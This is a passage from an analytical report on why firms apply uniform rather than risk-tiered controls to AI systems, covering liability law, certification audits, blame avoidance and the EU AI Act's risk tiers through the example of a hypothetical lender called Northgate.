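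Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* still found that judges held fewer mistaken beliefs about risk than jurors and were less inclined to demand zero risk. Jurors' errors were greatest where the probability of an accident was low and the loss large. Viscusi's *How Do Judges Think About Risk?* found that judges made errors of this kind too. A low risk rating is therefore probably easier to defend if it rests on how little harm a system could do rather than on how unlikely a serious harm is. Northgate can say that its summarizer could do little harm, at least while staff use it only for ordinary meetings.

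### From mock juries to boardrooms

At best, these mock trials show how people react to a company's analysis. They cannot show what managers expect juries to do, or whether managers change their policies as a result, and both are needed to explain uniform AI controls. They are also poor guides to the size of the threat. MacCoun notes that simulations can establish that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials, where the defence has time to explain what the company knew and why it acted as it did.

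Real punitive awards are rarer and smaller than the famous cases suggest. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, reports about 23 a year in Florida's state courts between 1989 and 1998, with just over 7 per cent in product liability cases. Over a slightly longer period, the median punitive award was about 0.7 times the compensation. Judges and settlements also reduce large awards. Vidmar cites Viscusi's earlier finding that plaintiffs in product cases ended up with 29 per cent of the original punitive award.

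Researchers disagree about whether real juries are harsher than judges. Eisenberg and colleagues, cited by Vidmar, compared verdicts from 1996 and found no substantial difference in how often juries and judges awarded punitive damages. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, also used verdicts from 1996 but found that juries awarded punitive damages more often and in larger amounts. They counted 63 awards of at least $100 million, 95 per cent of them made by juries. A board that remembers those awards could be more afraid than the averages justify.

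If fear of liability strongly affected safety, one might expect accident figures to reflect it. Viscusi's *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* compared American states with and without punitive damages on accident rates, chemical spills, medical malpractice injuries and other measures, and found no evidence of a significant deterrent effect. This makes a large effect on AI controls less plausible. It doesn't rule out an effect on paperwork, because a company can change its paperwork without having fewer accidents.

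General Motors seems to have discouraged its employees from describing risks. An investigation it commissioned in 2014, after a faulty ignition switch had killed people, described a list of words that employees were not supposed to use, including "defect", "dangerous", "serious" and "safety". The list was meant to prevent legal and regulatory trouble. Such a list would make it hard to sort systems into risk tiers, because a reviewer can hardly rate a system high-risk without words like these, whereas a form that is the same for every system could avoid them. But General Motors had faced some of the largest verdicts in the country, so it may not be typical, and nothing in the episode shows that it chose uniform controls.

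### What AI liability law rewards

A legislature could remove much of the danger in keeping a risk record by creating a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects firms from liability if they meet certain conditions. Its effect on AI controls would depend on whether firms qualify by completing a standard list of steps or by judging each risk sensibly.

Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, courts presume that a defendant used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise. This presumption doesn't depend on following any framework, so it gives firms no reason to prefer one kind of control over another. The Act also protects a defendant who discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including testing and feedback from other people. An internal review also qualifies, but only if the firm substantially complies with the generative AI guidance from NIST, the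 US standards agency, or with another recognized framework.

These protections mostly benefit firms that look for problems. Northgate would gain more from testing its scoring model rigorously than from filling in a twenty-page file on its summarizer, and the test results would help it even if they were embarrassing. The condition about frameworks, however, encourages uniformity, because the easiest way to prove "substantial" compliance may be to complete the same paperwork for every system.

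The protection is narrow, however. According to Tech Policy Press's *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*, the Act limits enforcement to a few listed harms. It bans discrimination only when it is intentional, and unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent. Only the state can sue under the Act, and it must first give the firm 60 days to fix the problem. The safe harbour therefore wouldn't help Northgate in an ordinary negligence claim, which jurors like Viscusi's would decide.

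Colorado offers no comparable protection. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The 2024 law would have required a risk-management programme, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The replacement also drops the requirement for impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

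The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when an automated system materially influences a consequential decision about matters such as lending, jobs or housing. It excludes low-stakes and routine uses. The law covers Northgate's scoring model. It doesn't cover the summarizer as long as people use it only to summarize information for human review, and it probably doesn't cover the chatbot if Northgate bans its use in lending decisions. For the scoring model, Northgate has to tell applicants about the system, explain refusals within 30 days, let people correct wrong data, offer a human review where commercially reasonable, and keep records for three years.

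Within that group the duties are much the same for every system, so Colorado combines a tiered scope with something close to a checklist. Completing the checklist will not protect Northgate if its model discriminates. Under the law, compliance is no defence to a breach of other laws, and courts will divide the fault between the developer and the firm using the system. A rejected applicant who sued for discrimination would care about refusal rates, which Northgate would know only if it had tested for them. This liability should encourage careful work on the risky system. But since the state no longer requires an impact assessment, a nervous lawyer may also advise against writing one.

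The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective product causes death, injury, property damage or loss of private data, the manufacturer has to compensate the people harmed, even if it wasn't negligent. A reasoned risk judgement is therefore no defence in itself, though it may help the manufacturer avoid selling a defective product.

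Checklists do have some value under the Directive. A court presumes that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety requirements, including any under the EU AI Act, that were meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. It presumes the same if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to meet every mandatory requirement and keep proof that they did. This is a reason to apply uniform controls to products under the same requirements, but not to give a summarizer the controls of a medical device. Northgate's rejected applicants could not use the Directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination.

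Insurers can ignore such distinctions altogether. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Such an exclusion could remove cover for claims about Northgate's summarizer and chatbot but not its scoring model, which is a collection of decision trees and generates no text or images. Neither a checklist nor a risk judgement would restore that cover. An insurer that covers AI on conditions could encourage good tiering if it asked about each use and priced it separately. However, such conditions may well favour uniform controls, because a single questionnaire for the whole firm is cheaper to process, though this is a guess about insurers' costs.

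There is little direct evidence that any of this has changed how firms control AI. Colorado's law has not taken effect, and the EU Directive does not yet apply. At FinCo, the financial firm whose low-risk proposals waited for months, executives acted because they feared data breaches, and the published account doesn't say whether they also feared lawsuits. Researchers could test this better by following similar firms in states with different liability rules and checking whether those facing more lawsuits put low-risk systems through more reviews, or only wrote less about the risks.

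## Why are uniform controls easier to audit?

A firm that wants a certificate or has large customers will have to show its AI controls to an outside auditor, who stays for a few days and can examine only a sample of the firm's systems. Uniform controls are easier to audit this way because the auditor can check every sampled system against the same requirements.

### An audit of 25 systems

Imagine that Northgate has grown and now runs 1,000 AI systems, 50 of them dangerous. An auditor picks 25 at random.

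Under the uniform policy, every system needs a signed approval before launch, so the auditor checks each of the 25 files for a signature. If one is missing, Northgate has clearly broken its own rule.

Under the tiered policy, only high-risk systems need the approval. A missing signature is therefore a violation only if the system is high-risk, and the auditor has to find out whether it is. For the meeting summarizer, that means asking who reads the notes and whether any manager has used them in a disciplinary hearing. The team that built the system can also contest the auditor's conclusion.

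| | Uniform policy | Tiered policy |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's question | Did someone approve the system? | Is the risk rating right, and did the system get the controls for its tier? |
| Evidence | A signature and a date | Interviews, test results and how staff really use the system |
| Time for 25 systems (invented) | 4 hours | 75 hours |
| Northgate's likely reply to a criticism | "We'll get it signed" | "We disagree about the risk" |

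Sampling is also a poor way to find the worst rating errors. If Northgate's raters have put five dangerous systems in the low tier, a random sample of 25 has only about a 12 per cent chance of including any of them, and the auditor would still have to recognize that it was misrated. Five missing signatures would be just as hard to find by sampling, but software could check all 1,000 approvals for blank fields overnight. That check wouldn't find a wrong rating, because the field is filled in.

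The rules for certification audits make ratings even harder to challenge. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces these rules, which require an auditor who records a failure to tie it to a specific requirement and set out the objective evidence. An auditor can easily do this for a missing signature, but can do it for a chatbot that should have been in the high tier only if Northgate's own criteria are precise enough to settle the matter.

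A compliance manager who expects such an audit has reason to avoid risk ratings, since the auditor can question each one. She could adopt a uniform policy. She could also make the tiering nominal by keeping the tiers but sending every system for approval anyway, so that she never has to explain a missing signature. This follows from the incentives, but showing how often it happens would take a survey of compliance managers.

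### Power's theory of auditing

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, developed the best-known theory of how audits change the organizations they examine. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how auditing had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment, and argued that people expected more of audits than audits could deliver. Organizations adapted by making themselves auditable, creating formal procedures and measures for auditors to inspect. A summary of his research for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research, gives the example of value-for-money audits, which were supposed to examine whether public policies worked but tended to look at costs and easily measured outputs.

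Power took the argument further in a 2004 lecture, *The Risk Management of Everything*. For an auditor, the *primary risk* is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong. The *secondary risk* is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power argued that organizations of all kinds were putting more and more effort into managing secondary risks. As their internal procedures multiplied, staff worried about being seen to break them and paid less attention to the original danger.

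At Northgate, the primary risk is that the scoring model wrongly refuses people credit, and a secondary risk is that an auditor finds an incomplete file. An employee who spends a day completing files reduces only the secondary risk. Power thought it was rational for each person in this position to guard against blame, even though the combined result was bad for everyone. One of his examples was university references, which had become so bland that employers hired consultants to investigate candidates instead.

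He also doubted that changing the law on auditors' liability would help much, because defensive habits were already part of how organizations worked. If the same is true of AI, a safe harbour like the one in Texas may change firms' paperwork only slowly.

In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discussed three weaknesses that critics had found in the theory: his book concentrated on Britain, tended to choose cases where the effect had already occurred, and did not explain what kept the effect going. The choice of cases matters most here, because examples of failed audits cannot show how often audits work.

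*Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) proposes an explanation for why auditing persists. People who produce records for auditors know that the records leave a lot out. But after producing them many times, these people come to treat the records as plain facts about performance and start keeping similar records of other things. In an AI committee, the number of completed approvals might gradually become the accepted measure of safety. Power's model is theoretical and concerns organizations in general rather than AI.

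### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification tests

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for managing AI, published in 2023. An organization can hire a certification body to audit it against the standard. The certificate covers the organization's *management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to manage its AI. It does not cover individual products, and the certification rules require it to include a statement that it does not authorize the labelling of products.

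ISO 42001 lists 38 controls in an annex but does not require every organization to adopt them all. According to *ISO 42001 controls*, a guide from the compliance vendor Konfirmity, an organization first works out which controls it needs to address its risks, then checks the annex for any it has missed. It records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, which must justify including or excluding each control in the annex. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes this document as the auditor's main starting point.

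Certification then runs in a three-year cycle. The times for the first two steps below come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* and *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

| Step | What the auditor does | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Reads the policies and other documents and judges whether the organization is ready | 1 to 2 days |
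| Stage 2 | Interviews staff and checks whether the controls work in practice | 3 to 9 days or more |
| Surveillance audits | Look at changes, complaints and earlier failures | Once in each of the next two years |
| Recertification | Reviews the whole management system again | Third year |

A further standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), covers the bodies that carry out these audits. It requires auditors to make sure that the client has used its risk assessment to identify the necessary controls, so a firm that ignored risk altogether should fail. Any pressure towards uniformity therefore comes from how firms and auditors apply the standard.

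Uniform controls are easier to audit partly because stage 2 also tests whether the organization follows its own policies and procedures. If Northgate promises to review every risk rating each quarter and misses a few, the auditor can record a failure. If it promises only one approval per system, there are fewer commitments it can fail to meet. Northgate can also write a single Statement of Applicability for everything the certificate covers. It may then justify human review once for the whole firm, without explaining how much more review the scoring model needs than the summarizer.

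Risk ratings are also harder to audit because auditors may have little experience with AI. Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, but only one year related to AI systems. The audit team must also understand AI risk assessment and the client's industry. In a week or so, such a team can confirm that Northgate has a method for rating its systems and uses it, but would struggle to re-rate many of the systems itself.

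### One answer for many customers and laws

Some firms seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification partly to standardize their answers to customers' questionnaires about AI risk, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. A bank buying software might ask whether a person reviews the output of the supplier's AI systems. A supplier that reviews everything can say yes to every customer, while one with risk tiers has to say that it depends on the system, explain the tiers and wait for further questions. Sales staff would probably prefer the simple answer, though it's unclear how much say they have over controls.

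Firms that operate under several laws have a similar reason to want one set of controls. In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) offer a set of 42. All three work for Credo AI, which develops software for AI governance, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. They began with over 100 controls for 50 kinds of risk and merged the overlapping ones until 41 remained. They then compared the set with Colorado's 2024 AI law, found no control that matched the duty to disclose discrimination by a high-risk system, and added one for responding to incidents. The set saves work where one control helps with several laws or standards, as a single documentation control does with the EU AI Act, the Colorado law and ISO/IEC 42001.

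Eisenberg and colleagues propose unified controls, but they want firms to set up each control differently for each use. For example, fairness testing would include a particular calculation where New York City's law on hiring software requires it. They leave the method for choosing the right set-up to future work, but they do provide a default list of actions that should suit any AI system. A busy firm could easily apply the default to everything, because that is the part it can use straight away.

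The framework does not measure how much any control reduces risk. Its creators validated it mostly by interviewing colleagues, and they say nobody has independently assessed whether it secures compliance. Colorado has since repealed the law they used to test it, but a firm that had adopted the documentation control would still need it to meet EU requirements. This supports the case for a shared set of controls.

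### Auditors' incentives

The organization under audit usually pays the auditor, who may therefore hesitate to fail it. In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies used AI in their main business. Two of them, both in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off compliance. Interviewees also described auditors who discussed their findings with the client before writing an official report, for instance in audits against ISO 27001, the information security standard. Some employees' bonuses depended on the company getting its certificate. The checks focused more on whether documents existed than on their quality, and auditors had to judge for themselves how much documentation was enough.

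This is weak evidence about auditors, because none of the 15 interviewees worked as one and the researchers found them through their own professional networks. Some of the contact between auditors and clients that made interviewees suspicious is also compulsory. The certification rules that NABCB reproduces require auditors to discuss each failure with the client to check that the evidence is accurate. The same rules forbid a certification body to advise its clients on managing AI, and someone who did not carry out the audit must make the final decision.

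Pressure to sign off, where it exists, probably weakens tiered controls more than uniform ones. An auditor who wants to keep a client can accept a doubtful low risk rating as a reasonable difference of opinion. Ignoring a missing signature is harder to excuse, because anyone who reopens the file will see that it is missing. Simple uniform rules therefore make it easier for an honest auditor to resist the pressure.

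### Internal audit at frontier AI companies

Large companies also have internal auditors, who examine how the company manages its risks and report to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) found that developers of the most advanced AI models had made little visible use of this kind of audit by December 2025. Outside specialists tested particular models for dangerous capabilities, and the companies held security certificates. But there was little evidence that anyone gave independent assurance about company-wide governance, or about whether the companies followed their own safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to make someone responsible for giving the board such assurance, but lets them decide how.

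Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the models themselves with audits of governance, such as who can stop a release. They judge governance audits to be cheaper and less disruptive, with longer-lasting results. Model audits, in their view, delay releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around a model's safeguards. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment, not on measurements.

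Frontier developers mostly started by paying for difficult tests of their models, although governance would have been easier to audit. The drift Power describes, towards whatever is easiest to audit, is therefore not inevitable, at least where a company and the people watching it worry about a specific danger. It could still happen later if boards judged their new internal auditors by the number of audits they completed, because governance audits would be the quickest way to raise that number.

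### Why outsiders need rules they can check

People outside a firm have good reason to want rules they can check. Suppose one of Northgate's teams can save 10,000 by skipping a validation and cares only about money. The audit covers 25 of 1,000 systems, so each system has a 2.5 per cent chance of selection. Even if the auditor always notices a missing validation, the penalty would have to exceed 400,000 to deter the team. If the team hides the omission behind a false low rating, and the auditor spots only one false rating in four, the penalty would have to exceed 1.6 million. If software checks every system for a validation record, any penalty above 10,000 is enough.

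That calculation assumes that the record is honest. The software won't catch a team that can get a signature without doing the work, and whether audited controls reduce harm is a separate question. But it is even harder to hold a firm to its word when it leaves no record. Ten of the 15 people whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed said that they had to take other companies' compliance on blind faith. Some felt that even a site visit would not settle the matter, and a rejected loan applicant cannot make one.

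Power is also less critical of auditing in his later work than in his early books. In *Artefacts of risk management*, an essay for the magazine *Risk & Regulation*, he accepts that well-designed checklists save lives when pilots and surgeons use them at the moment of decision. In his 2019 model, records can give a value a practical existence inside an organization that it would otherwise lack. He cites an earlier observation that the cost of caring for a hospital patient was only an economist's idea until accountants began to calculate it. Similarly, if Northgate had to report refusal rates by neighbourhood, its board would have figures on fairness to discuss.

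A rule can be easy to check without covering every system. "An underwriter looks at every refusal" applies only to the scoring model, but an auditor can test it by comparing the list of refusals with the underwriters' log. Northgate's uniform approval is easier to audit than its tiers mainly because it requires a visible action, while the tiers depend on someone's opinion of the risk.

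## How does fear of blame shape who gets which control?

Someone at Northgate has to decide each AI system's risk tier. If she rates a chatbot low-risk and it harms a customer, colleagues will ask who signed the form, but if she rates it high-risk and the launch slips by three months, they will probably complain about the process.

### Why blame outweighs credit

In political science, Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) described a similar imbalance. It argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Weaver added in Brookings' *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013) that people also pay more attention to bad news than to good. Politicians respond by keeping awkward questions off the agenda, finding scapegoats or passing the decision to somebody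 else.

Public managers also have reason to expect politicians to give them more blame for poor results than credit for good ones. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports a study in which Nielsen and Moynihan gave elected officials data on public service performance. The officials held managers more responsible after seeing the data, but only when the results were poor. An AI reviewer probably gets even less credit, since nobody thanks her for giving a low risk rating to a summarizer that works as expected.

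In *The Blame Game* (2010), the political scientist Christopher Hood sorted the ways officials avoid blame into three kinds. They can influence how an event looks, for instance by spinning the story. They can arrange responsibilities so that someone else gets the blame. Or they can choose policies and working methods that leave little to blame them for, such as strict protocols. An employee who followed the protocol can say that she had no choice. Northgate's uniform policy would protect its reviewer in the third way, because it removes the rating that someone could later call wrong.

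Blame avoidance can also favour tiers, depending on who would be blamed. If Northgate's board lets a named employee rate each system, the board can blame that employee when a rating turns out to be wrong. Directors might therefore be comfortable with tiers, while the people who do the rating would rather have one rule for everything.

Fear of blame is hard to prove as a motive. Boerbaitz, in a review of *The Blame Game*, notes that a researcher must either expose what officials wanted or guess it from the consequences. A director who sets up an advisory board after a failure may want to deflect blame, improve decisions or both. Hood replies that the motive doesn't always matter, since a defensive reorganization can still do some good. But it does matter when explaining why a firm has uniform controls, and it can be hard to identify because a reviewer who fears blame may fill in the same form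 as one who is being careful.

Professionals outside politics also guard against blame, which Power called managing secondary risk. When Britain tightened its money-laundering rules, the press expected accountants and lawyers to protect themselves by reporting a wave of doubtful cases to the authorities. The equivalent at Northgate would be to rate every doubtful AI system as high-risk. Power also noted that no individual or organization has a rational reason to be the first to stop. A reviewer who starts giving honest low ratings takes all the blame for the failures, while the whole firm shares the time saved.

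### The reviewer's choice

A small model, again with invented numbers, illustrates how far a reviewer's interests can differ from her employer's. If she rates a use low-risk, she faces blame B with probability q. If she rates it high-risk, she bears only d, her share of the harm from delay. She therefore rates it low-risk only if qB is less than d.

Suppose q is 0.01, B is 100 and d is 0.5. Her expected loss is 1 if she rates the use low and 0.5 if she rates it high, so she rates it high. Without the control, Northgate would have a 1 per cent chance of losing 500, an expected loss of 5. The control reduces that to 2.5, but the delay costs Northgate 20.

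With these values, she rates a use high whenever the chance of harm is above 0.5 per cent, although the control is worth the delay only above 8 per cent. She therefore overrates every use between those two figures. If most of Northgate's AI uses fall in that range, most will end up in the high tier, and the tiering will be nominal even though nobody intended it. A uniform policy would suit her even better, because colleagues would blame the policy for the delay as well.

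In the model, nobody blames her when a use fails after a full review. Suppose instead that the review halves the chance of harm and that people would blame her just as much for any harm that still occurred. A high rating would then give her 0.5 in expected blame plus her 0.5 share of the delay. The total of 1 is the same as for a low rating, so she would have no reason to prefer either. In this example, she prefers the high rating only because following the procedure excuses her.

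Northgate would have to change her incentives a lot to bring her decisions into line with its interests. It would have to cut the blame from 100 to 6.25, or raise her share of the cost of delay from 2.5 to 40 per cent. It could also cut the blame too far. If blame fell to 4, she would give a low rating to a use with a 10 per cent chance of harm, even though the control would have prevented an expected harm of 25 at a cost of 20.

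Blame also depends on whether anyone notices the harm. Suppose the scoring model has a 20 per cent chance of doing serious harm, but only one such failure in fifty is traced to the rating. The reviewer's expected blame is then 0.4, less than her share of the delay, so she rates the model low and Northgate forgoes a control that would have prevented harm of 50. Rejected applicants may never learn why the bank refused them, whereas a customer can post a chatbot's rude answer online within minutes, so fear of blame could leave the chatbot with more controls than the scoring model.

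### How common are defensive decisions?

In *C. Y. A.*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. They call a decision *defensive* when a manager believes one option is best for the organization but picks another to avoid personal consequences.

The managers reported an average of 2.5 defensive decisions. About 80 per cent reported at least one, and 17 per cent said that at least half of their decisions were defensive. Defensive decisions occurred at every level of the hierarchy. Managers reported fewer of them when their team tried to learn from failures instead of looking for a culprit (a correlation of −0.31), and somewhat fewer when they felt able to speak up to their superiors (−0.15).

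These figures are self-reported, and the correlations cannot show that a blaming team causes defensive decisions. Managers who make many defensive decisions may just see their colleagues as hostile. Managers also passed the invitation down to other managers, and Artinger and colleagues suspect that superiors with something to hide did not forward it, which would make the true figure higher. UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025) describes a newer study by Artinger's group, also in a German public administration, and notes that this study too seems to test correlations, although its abstract uses causal language.

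Choosing more public-spirited staff may not reduce defensive decisions much. *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (2022) surveyed 144 German public financial managers and found no significant direct link between their commitment to public service and their defensive decisions, though a sample of that size could miss a modest link.

Fear of blame may not fully explain managers' defensive decisions. Among the examples described by about 300 managers, 35 per cent involved avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19 per cent involved giving in to pressure from superiors. Most managers, unlike most doctors, did not see legal consequences as an important driver. One manager kept a senior manager despite expecting that person to damage the team, and parts of the team's service then stalled for 16 months. Another hired an internal applicant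 under pressure from above, although fairly confident that an outsider would do the job better.

An AI reviewer who wanted to avoid conflict would often give a low risk rating, because the team she is reviewing wants one. The survey is good evidence that managers protect themselves, but it doesn't show that self-protection usually leads to more control.

### Judging reviewers by procedure or by results

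Northgate could try to change what its reviewer has to answer for. Employers can judge people on how they reach a decision (*process accountability*) or on the result (*outcome accountability*). A reviewer who can defend herself by showing a completed form is working under a crude version of process accountability.

In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) reviewed laboratory experiments in which process accountability mostly did better than outcome accountability. People who expected to explain their reasoning searched for more information, gave more realistic probabilities and were less influenced by sunk costs. But participants usually didn't know what their evaluators considered good reasoning, so they had to prepare for any objection. Employees generally do know, and can settle for whatever the organization already accepts, including bad practices.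 In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said it helps most when people respect their audience, don't know its views and have no earlier decision to defend. A reviewer who knows that her head of compliance likes long files doesn't meet the second condition.

Process accountability may also suit some judgements better than others. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that it improved fairly simple judgements, but that the advantage disappeared in complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen) found no effect on accuracy in either kind of task. Rating AI uses is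 probably closer to the complex kind, because a tool's risk depends on where it is used. A summarizer that is harmless elsewhere may not be harmless when it replaces the human note-taker at a disciplinary hearing.

In the largest test, which ran for ten months, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament to three forms of accountability, as reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. Participants answered up to 137 questions about the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test. People in the process group earned half their score from countable activity, such as how often they updated forecasts and how many links they included, and half from trained forecasters' ratings of their explanations. People in the outcome group were scored on accuracy alone, and the hybrid group's score combined process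 and accuracy.

| What forecasters answered for | Average error of the group's combined forecast (0 is perfect, 2 is worst) |
|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 |
| Process and outcome | 0.297 |
| Outcome | 0.277 |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts, but forecasters held accountable for their process were better at sharing useful knowledge. In another comparison, people with no accountability did much worse than people accountable for outcomes (0.411 against 0.282, where lower is better), but Chang and colleagues admit that this comparison was poorly matched.

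Northgate could not simply copy the outcome group, because the forecasters learned the answers to about three questions a month, whereas serious AI failures are rare and may take years to surface. If a reviewer correctly rates 100 uses as low-risk, and each has a 1 per cent chance of harm, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will cause harm. Punishing her for it would mostly punish bad luck. It could also push her to stray too far from useful rules. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, found that outcome accountability had this effect, while process accountability made people follow rules too closely.

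Artinger and colleagues recommend rewarding good process, which seems to conflict with the tournament's results. The hybrid group's accuracy was closer to the outcome group's than to the process group's, which suggests a way to reconcile the two. For AI reviews, that could mean having knowledgeable colleagues read the reasons behind a sample of ratings, and checking over several years whether uses rated low-risk caused more harm than expected. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments involved people who review AI uses.

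### Sponsors who want a low rating

In practice, each AI project also has a *sponsor*, the manager who wants it launched and prefers a low rating because that gets it launched sooner. A sponsor with influence can complain to the reviewer's boss or hurt the reviewer's chances of promotion.

Suppose Northgate would lose 20 from delaying either the chatbot or the scoring model and 500 if either failed, and that people would trace any failure to the rating. A junior team sponsors the chatbot, while the head of lending sponsors the scoring model and can impose an extra penalty of 12 on the reviewer for a high rating.

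| | Chatbot | Scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 1% | 10% |
| Harm the control would prevent | 2.5 | 25 |
| Better rating for Northgate | Low | High |
| Reviewer's cost if she rates it low | 1 | 10 |
| Reviewer's cost if she rates it high | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| Rating she gives | High | Low |

Both ratings are wrong, and the more dangerous system gets the lighter control. A little pressure from sponsors would help by offsetting the reviewer's excessive caution. But once the burden of that pressure on her exceeds 7.5, she starts to give low ratings to uses that need the control. The pressure is likely to be strongest for the projects that matter most to the business, which may also affect the most customers.

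A uniform rule defends against this. If every system needs independent validation, the head of lending has no rating to argue about, and a junior reviewer can truthfully say she can't waive the rule. Such a rule could have helped the manager who hired the weaker internal applicant. A sponsor may still ask for an exemption, but an exemption from a rule that binds everyone else is harder to hide than a generous rating.

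The reviewer would get most of the same protection from a tiered rule with fixed criteria, such as "any system that influences a lending decision is high-risk", because it would also leave her little discretion. Such a rule could still treat the summarizer differently from the scoring model. But fixed criteria are harder to write for new kinds of AI, and the head of lending may have a say in writing them. A small compliance team facing powerful sponsors might reasonably settle for a single uniform rule it can enforce.

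### Equal treatment

Some people want uniform rules because they think such rules are fair. If two teams at Northgate build similar chatbots and different reviewers put them in different tiers, one team waits months longer for no good reason. Staff may suspect favouritism, and they may be right. Organizations often adopt formal procedures to meet demands for fairness as well as rationality, according to the 2014 review by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock.

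According to the same review, people react badly to controls that make them look lazy or incompetent. A team might take a high-risk rating as a judgement on its work, even if the rating only reflects what the system is used for. When every team completes the same file, nobody has reason to feel singled out, which may make a uniform policy easier to introduce in a firm where departments distrust each other.

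But treating people equally means treating similar cases alike, and a meeting summarizer is not similar to a model that decides who gets a mortgage. Northgate can address the teams' complaint by publishing its criteria, having two reviewers rate the same sample of systems and letting teams appeal. Its customers also have a claim to equal treatment, and the scoring model needs far more checking than the summarizer to keep loan applicants and readers of meeting notes equally safe from Northgate's mistakes.

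## What do risk-tiered AI laws say about proportionality?

A reviewer who fears blame for a light check would be safer if the law made clear that a light check was enough. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to doing so. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act before its main duties for high-risk systems took effect. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the combined text.

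### The four tiers

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, describes four levels of risk. A firm usually finds its system's level by looking up what the system is for, not by estimating probability or severity.

| Tier | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, "nudification" apps | Ban |
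| High | Credit scoring, CV sorting, exam marking, AI in robot-assisted surgery | A long list of duties before launch and during use |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No duties specific to the tier |

If Northgate lends to people in the EU, its loan-scoring model is high-risk because it assesses their creditworthiness. For its chatbot, the only requirement is that users are told it is a machine, unless this is obvious. The meeting summarizer creates almost no duties for Northgate, though the vendor may have to mark the text as AI-generated.

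In Kaplow's terms, the list of high-risk uses is a rule, because its content is set in advance. The Commission can add uses, but only in areas the list already covers, and it must consider factors such as how many people a use could harm, whether they can opt out and how reversible the outcome is. A firm can then look up whether a use is high-risk without weighing those factors itself.

### The exemption for minor roles

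Article 6(3) softens the list. A system used for a listed purpose escapes the high tier if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. It must also meet one of four conditions, which lending software can illustrate:

| Condition | Possible example at Northgate |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting loan documents by type |
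| It improves work that a person has already finished | Correcting the grammar of an underwriter's decision |
| It detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing human judgement | Flagging an unusual decision for a second look |
| It does preparatory work for an assessment | Translating an applicant's documents |

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their finances or behaviour. Northgate's scoring model does this, so it stays in the high tier even if an underwriter looks at every refusal.

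A firm that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons before launch, register the system in an EU database and show its assessment to the authorities on request. The Omnibus removed the summary of those reasons from the database entry, but the firm must still keep the full assessment. These rules won't reassure a lawyer who worries about written risk judgements, because the Act requires one for lighter treatment.

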